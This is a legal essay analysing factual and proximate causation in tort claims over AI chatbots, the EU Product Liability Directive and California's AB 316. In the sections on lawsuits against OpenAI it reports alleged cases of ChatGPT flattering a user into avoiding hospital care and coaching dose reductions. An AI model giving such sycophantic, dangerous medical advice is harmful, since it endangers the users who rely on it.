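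The judge told jurors that a company could not avoid responsibility just because "some other condition or event" was also a substantial factor. The jurors could hold the companies liable only for harm from the design or operation of the platforms, according to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*. Kaley's lawyer illustrated the instruction with a cupcake, which he said contained very little baking soda but would not have risen without it (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*). The baking soda, his example of a substantial factor, was therefore also a but-for cause.

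On 25 March 2026 the jury found for Kaley. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jurors recorded that negligent design or operation was a substantial factor in her harm, and that the failure to warn was too. They also found that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor. Ten of the 12 jurors supported the verdict, one more than the law required. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000, and the same amounts again in punitive damages, according to MLex.

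The verdict form did not ask how much of Kaley's distress would have existed anyway, so we cannot tell whether the jurors awarded damages for her whole illness or only for its worsening. In June, Kuhl refused to order a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeals appear to be pending as of early December 2026.

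### When nobody knows who did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose pellet it was, so each man was only 50% likely to have fired it. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable because neither could.

This rule could fit an AI case with few defendants. Suppose a man asks two companies' chatbots whether two drugs are safe to mix. Both wrongly answer that they are, and he acts on one of the answers and is harmed, but there is no record of which one he followed. Both companies were negligent, both are before the court, and one of them caused the harm.

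*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved a much larger group, the many companies that had sold DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage. Some daughters of women who took DES later developed cancer, but by then they could not identify which company had made the pills their mothers took decades earlier. The same court made each manufacturer pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless the manufacturer proved that it could not have supplied the pills. The supreme courts of Illinois and Iowa refused to adopt this rule, known as market-share liability.

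Market-share liability is poorly suited to AI. DES manufacturers used the same formula, so a company's share of sales roughly matched its share of the harm. Two chatbots with equal numbers of users can differ greatly in how often they give dangerous advice, and the rule would make the safer company pay for the other's failures. Account records also usually identify the provider. The rule fits better if several companies host copies of the same freely downloadable model and a victim cannot discover which copy a fraudster used. Even then, the victim knows the model's developer and may be able to sue it instead.

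In the English case *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after inhaling asbestos while working for several employers. Doctors could not tell which employer's fibres were responsible. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk of the disease.

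A comparable AI case might involve a teenager who talked for months to two companies' companion chatbots, both of which encouraged self-harm. Psychiatrists may never be able to tell which conversations mattered. But English courts treat *Fairchild* as a narrow exception for cases in which scientists cannot determine the cause and the competing risks work in much the same way. It would not apply if the competing risk were bullying or bereavement, which work differently from a chatbot's encouragement. It also would not help a claimant whose only difficulty is a deleted chat log.

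### Loss of a chance

Some courts treat a lost chance of a better outcome as an injury in itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor negligently failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began, so he would probably have died anyway. Massachusetts' highest court still let his family recover $328,125, or 37.5% of the $875,000 at which the jury valued his death.

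In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused a similar claim by three votes to two. A doctor had wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, and the resulting delay in treatment reduced the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He received nothing, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

Loss of chance suits a case in which a clinic's diagnostic program misses a tumour, because doctors have survival statistics for most cancers at each stage. It also suits the facts of a case in which a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to wait until morning. But the Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, so a claimant would have to persuade a court to extend it to a software company. The doctrine suits a car crash less well, because there are no statistics on how often a driver groping for a dropped phone looks up when an alarm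 sounds.

### When the company holds the evidence

Often the facts are knowable but the claimant does not have them. In American litigation, each side must hand over relevant records before trial, a process called discovery. For a chatbot, those records include the conversation, the deployer's hidden instructions to the model, the safety alerts, and internal test results.

Records can be lost before anyone asks for them. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses electronic evidence through a lack of reasonable care, a judge may remedy the harm to the other side. The judge may also tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party destroyed it to keep it from the other side. Deletion under a routine policy will seldom meet that condition, so a claimant's lawyer should demand early that the company keep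 the records. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted.

Companies also withdraw models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine family's suit, from ChatGPT in February 2026. An expert who wants to repeat a conversation needs the same version of the model, with the same instructions, settings and stored memories, because a newer version may behave quite differently.

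Even the right version may give different answers to the same question, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. This affects the counterfactual, but not the proof of what the chatbot told the user, which is in the log. If experts ask a corrected pharmacy assistant the customer's question 1,000 times and it gives the right answer 900 times, the chance that the correction would have prevented her bleed falls from 42% to about 38%.

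### Presuming that a warning would have worked

A claimant who did not receive a warning has to prove what she would have done with one, and hindsight may have influenced her testimony. Courts in some states, including Texas, Missouri and New Jersey, therefore apply a "heeding presumption" that a user would have followed an adequate warning. The defendant can rebut it with evidence that this user would have ignored the warning, such as a habit of ignoring similar ones.

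California courts do not apply the presumption. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a suit over the suicide of a man who had taken an antidepressant, a federal court applying California law declined to apply it. The claimants in the San Francisco chatbot proceeding will therefore probably need evidence about the individual user, and *K.G.M.* suggests that evidence from an expert and a parent might be enough to reach a jury. The Los Angeles Superior Court left the question to the jury in that case, although Kaley had not read Instagram's terms of service. Her expert said that the warnings should have been large and prominently placed, and her mother testified that she would never have given Kaley a phone if she had known of the dangers.

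### The EU's new product liability rules

European Union legislation helps claimants with proof. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes companies strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive, under which the status of software was disputed, still governs older products.

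The directive lists who can be liable:

- the manufacturer, which includes a software developer and a company that puts its own name on someone else's product
- the maker of a defective component, such as an AI model inside a larger system
- a company that substantially modifies a product after its sale
- the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, or failing them the company that stores and ships the product
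- a distributor or, in some cases, an online marketplace that fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request.

A business that only uses an AI system is not on the directive's list. The directive would cover the developer of a diagnostic program but would not normally cover a clinic that bought it.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. This is a large change in countries such as Germany, where civil procedure has no equivalent of American discovery.

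Under Article 10 the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court sometimes presumes the defect or the link. It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It presumes the causal link if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. It must also presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

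Under Article 13, a defendant cannot reduce its liability to the victim by showing that a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and they have moved at different speeds. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published its draft in September 2025. If a state is late, a victim cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state.

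The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have allowed courts, under certain conditions, to presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who says that a clinic used a sound program carelessly must therefore rely on national negligence law.

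### The pharmacy customer again

The table applies each rule to the customer's $1,000,000 loss, before any reduction for her own fault.

| Rule | Result | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 42% is not more likely than not | Nothing |
| Multiple sufficient causes | Does not apply, because the wrong answer could not harm her unless she took the drug | Nothing |
| Loss of chance | 42% of the loss | $420,000 |
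| Heeding presumption | The 70% chance that she would have listened becomes a certainty, which leaves 60% | $1,000,000 |
| EU directive | The court presumes the causal link | $1,000,000, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption |

The loss-of-chance award depends on how the court measures the chance. Before the customer took the ibuprofen, the wrong answer had raised her risk of bleeding from 2.9 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. A court that paid only for that increase of 0.21 percentage points would award $2,100. But she did bleed, so a better measure is the probability that the wrong answer caused her bleed, which is 42%.

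The chain can try to rebut the heeding presumption by pointing to the packet's warning, which she ignored. To rely on the presumption, she must also frame her claim as a failure to warn.

Under the directive, the chain counts as a manufacturer because it built the assistant, and the model company may be liable as the maker of a component. If the chain had only offered another company's assistant under that company's name, it could probably have escaped liability by identifying a responsible company in the EU. Once she had proved a defect, the court would presume that it caused the bleeding, because bleeding is the kind of damage one would expect from a wrong answer about ibuprofen and warfarin.

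The defect may be harder to prove. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The chain would argue that the assistant's answer is information too. The customer would argue that the assistant is software, which the directive covers, and that software that gives dangerous answers is unsafe. Her argument is better because the assistant produced the dangerous answer itself, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake.

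The chain could then use her own statistics to rebut the presumed causal link, since they imply a 58% chance that she would have bled anyway. That might succeed in Ireland, where civil courts ask what is more likely than not. It would probably fail in Germany, where a court must be convinced of a fact and a 58% chance falls far short of that. The directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, so the same presumption can help a claimant much more in one country than in another.

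### Liability without causation?

Critics object that these rules make defendants pay for injuries they did not cause. Of 50 customers who bleed after a wrong answer, 29 would have bled anyway. Under loss of chance, each of those 29 receives $420,000 for a bleed the chain did not cause, while the other 21 receive less than half of their losses. In *Gregg v Scott*, Lord Hoffmann warned that replacing probable causation with possible causation would be such a radical change that it should be left to Parliament.

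The but-for test also produces errors, and in this example they all favour the chain. Its assistant causes 21 of the 50 bleeds. If each costs $1,000,000, the harm is $21 million, yet the chain pays nothing because no individual customer can prove more than a 42% probability that the assistant caused the bleed. Under loss of chance, it would pay 50 × $420,000, also $21 million. Damages may never average out this way for a doctor who makes one mistake, but they will for a company whose software gives the same wrong answer thousands of times. Lord Nicholls, who dissented in *Gregg*, thought it irrational to compensate a patient fully for losing a chance slightly above one half and to give nothing for a chance slightly below it.

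The heeding presumption is harder to defend on these numbers. If all 50 customers rely on it and the chain cannot rebut it, the chain pays $50 million for $21 million of harm. A court with good statistics should prefer to award a share of the loss. But it should not award a share when the probability of causation is below 50% and full damages when it is above 50%, because defendants as a group would then pay for more harm than they caused.

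Presumptions have a different justification when the statistics are missing because the defendant kept poor records. The pharmacy chain decides what its assistant logs and how long to keep old versions, and the customer has no say in either. If the chain risks losing the case whenever evidence is missing, it has a reason to keep the evidence that could clear it.

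## Step three: was this the kind of harm that made the conduct risky?

The step after factual cause is proximate cause, also called scope of liability. Under this rule, the café with the wet floor does not have to pay for the collision with the cyclist. Judges developed the rule in older cases about trains, ships and lamps, which matter for AI because they settle how much of an accident a defendant must have been able to foresee.

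### The leading cases

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), two guards helped a man board a moving train, and he dropped a package wrapped in newspaper. The fireworks inside exploded, and scales at the far end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf, who sued the railway. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards may have been careless with the man's package, but nothing about it suggested a danger to someone standing so far away. *Palsgraf* limits who can sue, but it seldom prevents a chatbot's user from suing, because the person who asks the question is the most foreseeable victim of a wrong answer.

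*The Wagon Mound* (1961) limits liability for carelessness to the kinds of harm that were reasonably foreseeable. A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, although anyone could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways. The Privy Council in London, then Australia's final court of appeal, held that the shipping company did not have to pay for the fire damage.

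In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp to explore the hole, the lamp fell in, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him severely. The explosion was unforeseeable, but a child playing with a paraffin lamp could obviously get burned, and the House of Lords held that this was enough.

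Together, these cases mean the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but not necessarily the exact way it came about. The extent of the harm need not be foreseeable either, which matters most for unusually vulnerable victims (step six).

Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts expresses the same idea without the word "foreseeable". It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, a rule lawyers call the risk standard. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so he is not liable for the broken toe. In a product case, the relevant risk is the one that made the product defective.

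### How general should the description be?

The result often depends on how specifically the court describes the harm. Almost any accident is foreseeable if described vaguely enough and unforeseeable if described in enough detail.

| Description of the pharmacy customer's injury | Foreseeable? | Right level? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives this customer this sentence on this evening, and her old ulcer bleeds | No | Too narrow, because no precaution depends on these details |
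| The assistant gives wrong advice about combining drugs, and a customer follows it and bleeds | Yes | Yes, because this is why a careful company would test the assistant's drug advice |
| The assistant leads to some kind of harm | Yes | Too broad, because it would include a car crash on the way to buy the ibuprofen |

A court can find the right level by working from the reason the conduct was careless:

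1. Name the precaution that the defendant should have taken.
2. List the dangers that made the precaution worth taking.
3. Describe the injury using only facts that matter to those dangers.
4. Ask whether the injury, so described, is on the list.

The House of Lords reasoned in much this way in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000). A London council had left a rotten boat lying beside a block of flats. Two boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and broke his back. The Court of Appeal ruled against him because it described the foreseeable danger as a child climbing onto the boat and falling through the planks. The House of Lords reversed that decision, describing the danger more broadly as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt. Lord Hoffmann pointed out that the council should have removed the boat anyway, so guarding against the wider danger would have cost it nothing more.

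A broader allegation of carelessness lets more dangers count as reasons for the precaution, but it can make factual cause harder to prove. If the pharmacy customer alleges that the chain should never have offered the assistant, her chance of proving factual cause falls from 42% to 21%. This tradeoff answers the possible objection that the method only moves the problem because a claimant can describe the carelessness as broadly as she likes.

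The right level also depends on which element of the claim the court is considering. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a case about a lorry parked beside a motorway, the California Supreme Court explained that judges look at broad categories of conduct and harm to decide whether a duty exists. Jurors then look more closely at the facts to decide breach and causation. A ruling that chatbot companies owe their users a duty of care, like the one in *Garcia*, therefore does not settle whether a particular injury is within the scope of liability.

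### Are AI outputs too unpredictable?

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that AI systems strain this part of the law. A developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in response to a new question, nor can a user predict which steps an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, will take to follow a vague instruction. Yao concludes that if neither can foresee the mechanism of harm, proximate cause becomes "a legal fiction applied retroactively" and no longer meaningfully limits liability.

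The premise is true, but under *Hughes* nobody has to foresee the mechanism. Most of Yao's own examples involve ordinary kinds of harm with surprising details. In one, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Nobody would have predicted that deal, but an obvious risk of letting software negotiate unsupervised is that it will make a deal its user does not want.

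The legal scholar Anat Lior, whose reply Yao discusses, argues that courts can assess foreseeability more generally, because failures of AI systems to behave as intended are foreseeable as a class even when the individual failures are not. This is right, but the class has to be narrower than "AI failures", which includes both a chatbot that insults a customer and an agent that deletes a company's files. A developer would guard against these in different ways. If it were enough that AI systems sometimes fail, every injury involving one would be within the scope of liability, and Yao would be right that the limit had disappeared.

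Yao accepts that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties. That is true, but courts divide the loss through comparative fault, after deciding proximate cause separately for each defendant. The developer, the deployer and the user can all be proximate causes of one injury. Yao's point still matters in practice, because describing the harm in general terms keeps more parties in the case, and the jury must then divide the loss among them. Yao proposes dividing it using logs of the interaction between user and system, and that proposal should be considered along with the choice of a standard for deployers.

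Foreseeability is a harder problem when the kind of harm is new. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that some machine-learning systems can cause harm that is not foreseeable in the legal sense, and that even strict liability normally requires the defendant to have been able to foresee the type of harm. They propose guarantee schemes, funded at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate victims who cannot win in court. The problem they describe is real but has so far been uncommon, because most of the injuries in the AI suits are of familiar kinds, such as crashes, overdoses and untreated illness. The best candidate for a new kind may be the worsening of a user's delusions over months of conversation with a chatbot. Even there, unforeseeability is likely to leave only the earliest victims uncompensated, because the first publicised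 cases make later ones foreseeable.

### Can the AI's own "decision" break the chain?

An AI system's output is usually the danger that the company had a duty to control, so the company generally cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted on its own. Similarly, a zoo that leaves a cage open cannot escape liability by arguing that the tiger chose to walk out. Some later events do relieve a company of liability, but these are mainly the deliberate acts of other people, and an AI system is not a person. Step four and the section on crime discuss those acts.

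Air Canada made a version of this argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), cited the case as an attempt to use the defence and knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it.

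California has now abolished the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars the defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant, so it covers deployers as well as developers.

The statute leaves every other defence in place, and it expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet had feared that judges would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses records in *AB 316* (2025) that the Senate made a late amendment, on 2 September 2025, to clarify that defendants could still present other defences and evidence.

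In the pharmacy case, the chain could not argue that the model alone chose to give the wrong answer. It could still argue that the customer would have bled anyway, that nobody could have foreseen such an answer, or that the pharmacist and the customer were at fault. It could also blame the model company, which is an "entity", but it could not ask the jury to assign a percentage of fault to the model itself.

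The statute bars the argument that "the AI did it" but not the argument that "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it", and the two can be hard to tell apart. One way to separate them is to imagine that an ordinary programming error had produced the same output. If the argument would still make sense, it is about foreseeability or causation. If it works only because the system supposedly decided for itself, the statute bars it.

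The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The Senate Appropriations Committee thought it might help more claimants win, but the effect is likely to be small if no defendant was winning with the defence before. The statute also might not apply to injuries before 2026, since provisions of California's Civil Code are not retroactive unless expressly declared to be.

### What makes a risk foreseeable

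The evidence about whether a company could have foreseen a risk can differ between two claims about the same event. The fire in Sydney Harbour also damaged ships at the wharf, and their owners brought a separate suit, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966). This time the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire, and the shipping company lost. The wharf's owners had a reason not to press that point in their own suit, because their welders had started the fire. Chatbot users face a similar difficulty, because the more obvious they say the danger was to the company, the more easily the company can reply that they should have seen it too.

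Internal tests are strong evidence because they can show what the company knew, beyond what it admitted knowing in a published safety report. Complaints and earlier incidents can show that it had notice of the danger, and American courts require less similarity between an earlier incident and the injury when a claimant uses the incident to prove notice. Even the company's warnings can count against it, since a company that tells users to check the answers knows they may be wrong.

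Ignorance is a poor defence for a company that avoided testing, because courts also consider what a reasonable company would have discovered.

The evidence must also have been available while the company could still have prevented the injury, because a company can respond only to what it knew or should have known at the time. A study published a year after the injury may help prove that the product was defective, but not that the company had been told.

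### The pastor's delayed care

Scott Winters, the Florida pastor whose case resembles the pharmacy example, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law, the legal organisation that represents him, has published his allegations in its *Winters Complaint* (2026). He had used ChatGPT for about a year when he began having dizzy spells in June 2025. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed a nervous system disorder, assured him that he was right to stay in his recliner, and praised him for resisting church members who wanted him to go to hospital. On 13 July, hours after it had allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous, he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. His doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he had moved so little.

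A careful company would test medical advice because people may follow it when it is wrong, and either do something harmful or fail to get treatment. Winters says both happened. Long immobility is a well-known cause of blood clots, and untreated clots are dangerous, so his injury fits the risk closely, even though the sequence described in full is bizarre and nobody at OpenAI could have predicted it.

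Factual cause may be harder for him to prove. His doctors also thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizzy spells. If so, the clots may have begun to form before he took to the recliner, and his better argument is that ChatGPT delayed his treatment. OpenAI could reply that emergency workers had examined him on 8 June and found him stable.

The evidence of foreseeability in his complaint varies in usefulness, because some of it is later than the injury.

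| Evidence | Date | Could it have warned OpenAI before 13 July 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o called for more research on emotional overreliance and on medical uses | August 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous" | April 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI allegedly tightened its usage rules on personalised medical advice | October 2025 | No |
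| Researchers found that ChatGPT Health, a later product, missed more than half of the emergencies in a test with 960 responses | 2026 | No |

California's Evidence Code generally prevents claimants from using a safety improvement made after an injury, such as the change of rules here, to prove negligence. The aim is to avoid discouraging companies from making improvements. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this restriction does not apply to strict product liability. Winters makes both kinds of claim, so a court might let the jury consider the new rules for the strict liability claim but not for the negligence claim.

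How the complaint describes the defect matters. In one paragraph, Tech Justice Law argues that GPT-4o was less safe than consumers expect because they would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions" in a mental health crisis. Encouraging such convictions may be a defect, but not because it risks causing an embolism. The next paragraph identifies the risk as medical misinformation, which fits his injury much better.

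Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Under California law, a court can presume that a defendant who broke a statute was careless, but, as with the risk standard, only if the injury is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner had broken a law that required pens for animals on board, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep into the sea. The claimant lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. Winters's claim fits the rule better, because licensing laws exist to protect patients from incompetent advice. He must still persuade the court that a company can practise medicine through a chatbot. He also relies on a statute about AI systems that imply they hold a medical licence, but it took effect nearly six months after his injury.

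### The epilepsy drug

In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI in California over her death from a seizure. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule to reduce her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports their claim that she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero, and notes that no court has tested whether this contributed to her death.

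On proximate cause, her parents' case is even stronger than Winters's. The main danger of stopping an anti-seizure drug is a seizure, so it is hard to find a reasonable description of her death that makes it unforeseeable. An earlier conversation also supports their case. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that Wan asked, apparently about an antidepressant, whether she could cut the pills without telling her doctor, and that ChatGPT replied "yes, you can absolutely do that."

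The dispute is more likely to be about factual cause and Wan's own choices. Dupré writes that Wan's medication had become less effective around 2021 and that she had begun having seizures almost every day. OpenAI could argue that she might have died even on the full dose. Her parents would need medical evidence about how much reducing the dose increased her risk, just as the pharmacy customer needs medical evidence about ibuprofen.

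OpenAI's general position is that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). That position may help OpenAI argue that users should have consulted a doctor. It does not help on foreseeability, because OpenAI is in effect recognising that relying on a chatbot in place of a doctor is risky.

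An earlier death may become evidence of notice in both suits. Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025 after following ChatGPT's advice, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. That was six weeks before Winters's embolism, but Nelson's parents did not sue until May 2026, after Wan's death. The overdose is evidence of notice only if OpenAI learned of it in time, which discovery might reveal. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Nelson's conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since strengthened its responses in sensitive situations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

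The suits are a warning to companies that launch health chatbots now, whether or not the claimants win. A deployer that has read about them cannot easily claim it never imagined a customer would follow wrong advice about a drug.

### The pharmacy customer's bleed

The pharmacy customer should pass this step easily. The answer about ibuprofen was wrong because the combination with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, and she bled. The extra risk was only 3 in 1,000, but a harm does not have to be likely to be foreseeable. The chain would struggle to claim it had not thought of the danger, because its own system flagged the exchange and alerted a pharmacist.

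Suppose instead that she had an unknown allergy to ibuprofen, and the tablet sent her into shock. The right answer might well have prevented this, so the wrong one could be a factual cause. But people on warfarin are no more likely than anyone else to be allergic to ibuprofen, and allergy had nothing to do with why the answer was wrong. Under the risk standard, the chain would not have to pay. A court that described the risk loosely as "harm from wrong drug advice" would miss this distinction.

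The model company's position depends on what it knew about how its customers would use the model. If it advertised the model to pharmacies, or knew that the chain was building a health assistant, wrong drug advice was as foreseeable to it as to the chain. If it sold a general model under a contract that prohibited medical uses, the chain's breach of that contract helps the company's defence. But the prohibition also suggests that the company knew the model might give bad medical advice.

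## Step four: when the user's own act comes between

The user nearly always does something between a chatbot's answer and an injury. The pharmacy customer takes the ibuprofen. Bowen Wan allegedly cut her dose, and Scott Winters allegedly stayed in his recliner. Lawyers call this an intervening act, and it usually doesn't change the company's liability. An intervening act that does relieve the company of liability is called a superseding cause, and the claim then fails even though the company was at fault and its fault was a factual cause of the injury.

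### When an intervening act supersedes

Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts applies the risk standard from step three. The defendant remains liable if the injury came from one of the risks that made its conduct wrongful, even if a later act helped cause the injury. Wrong medical advice is dangerous because people follow it, so a company that gives such advice does not escape liability just because a user followed it.

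California treats superseding cause as a defence, so the defendant has to prove it. The state's standard jury instruction, which covers the acts of third parties, requires the defendant to show that the later act was highly unusual, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that the harm differed in kind from what the defendant's own conduct made likely. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant loses on this point, whereas the claimant would lose if the evidence on factual cause were evenly balanced.

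English courts look more closely at how reasonably the victim behaved. In *McKew v Holland & Hannen & Cubitts* (1969), an employer's negligence had left a man with a leg that sometimes gave way. He started down a steep staircase with no handrail, the leg gave way, and he broke his ankle. The House of Lords held that he had acted so unreasonably that the employer did not have to pay for the ankle. In *Wieland v Cyril Lord Carpets*, decided the same year, a woman had to wear a neck collar after an accident the defendant caused. The collar kept her from using her bifocals properly, and she fell on stairs. She recovered damages for the fall because she had done nothing unreasonable.

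McKew was careless but did not intend to be hurt, whereas a person who takes his own life intends the harm. Courts have long applied a separate rule to suicide.

### The traditional rule on suicide, and its exceptions

Under the traditional rule, suicide is a superseding cause as a matter of law. The theory is that the victim chose freely, so the judge ends the case without asking a jury whether the death was foreseeable. The Washington Supreme Court's February 2026 decision in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* describes how the rule worked in *Arsnow v. Red Top Cab* (1930). A taxi severely injured a man, who later killed himself. His widow lost because she could not prove that the injuries had caused delirium or an uncontrollable impulse.

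That proof would have brought her within an exception for mental states the defendant caused. In California, the leading case is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), about a man who killed himself after the defendants allegedly threatened and humiliated him. The Court of Appeal treated careless and intentional defendants differently. A careless defendant is liable only if it caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse. If the victim understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself, the suicide is a superseding cause and the careless defendant is not liable. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, whether or not the victim could control himself.

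English law makes it easier for families to recover damages when the person who died was ill but still in control. Thomas Corr suffered a serious head injury from a machine at a car factory in 1996, became severely depressed, and killed himself almost six years later. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held his employer liable for the death. Corr knew what he was doing, but depression impaired his judgement so badly that his decision was not free and informed. Depression was a foreseeable result of the accident, and his widow did not have to prove that suicide was separately foreseeable.

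Another exception depends on a special relationship, such as a hospital's with its patient or a jail's with its prisoner. The California Supreme Court limited this exception in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally killed himself after pastors at his church had counselled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to make such a referral, even if they know of the risk of suicide. It worried that liability would discourage people from offering counselling.

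*Nally* is a ruling about duty, but it would help a chatbot company here. The company can compare its product to the pastors, since both talk with troubled people without being their doctor. It can also argue that fear of liability would make chatbots turn away users who have nobody else to talk to. However, the duty the court rejected was a duty to refer someone for treatment. A family that accuses a chatbot of encouraging a suicide is complaining about what the system did to the user, and *Nally* protects the company much less against that claim.

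The remaining exception applies when suicide is the risk that the defendant should have guarded against. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), London police knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk and carelessly failed to protect him. A doctor had found him to be of sound mind. The House of Lords halved the damages, but held that the police could not use his deliberate suicide as a defence, because the purpose of their duty was to prevent it.

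### The Amazon decision

*Scott* applies this reasoning to a company that sells to the public. Four people aged 17 to 27 killed themselves with a chemical bought on Amazon. According to their families, bereaved parents had been warning the company since 2018, but its website kept recommending other products that would help with a suicide. An appeals court dismissed the suits under *Arsnow*, but the Washington Supreme Court unanimously reinstated them.

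The court explained that *Arsnow* made sense on its facts because suicide was not an ordinary risk of careless driving. It contrasted *Arsnow* with *Hunt v. King County* (1971), in which a hospital knew that its patient was suicidal. The families' allegations against Amazon resembled *Hunt*, so a jury should decide whether the deaths were foreseeable. Amazon may still argue misuse as a defence. A recent Nevada ruling also departs from the old rule, but many other states still follow the old rule.

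Lawyers at Reed Smith, a firm that defends manufacturers, call the decision "palpably wrong" and point out that the chemical has legitimate uses. Amazon argued that there is no principled way to say how much misuse obliges a seller to withdraw a product. This is a fair objection to a duty to stop selling, which would affect every legitimate buyer. The objection is weaker for a chatbot, because the company can change how the system responds to one user in danger without changing anyone else's conversations.

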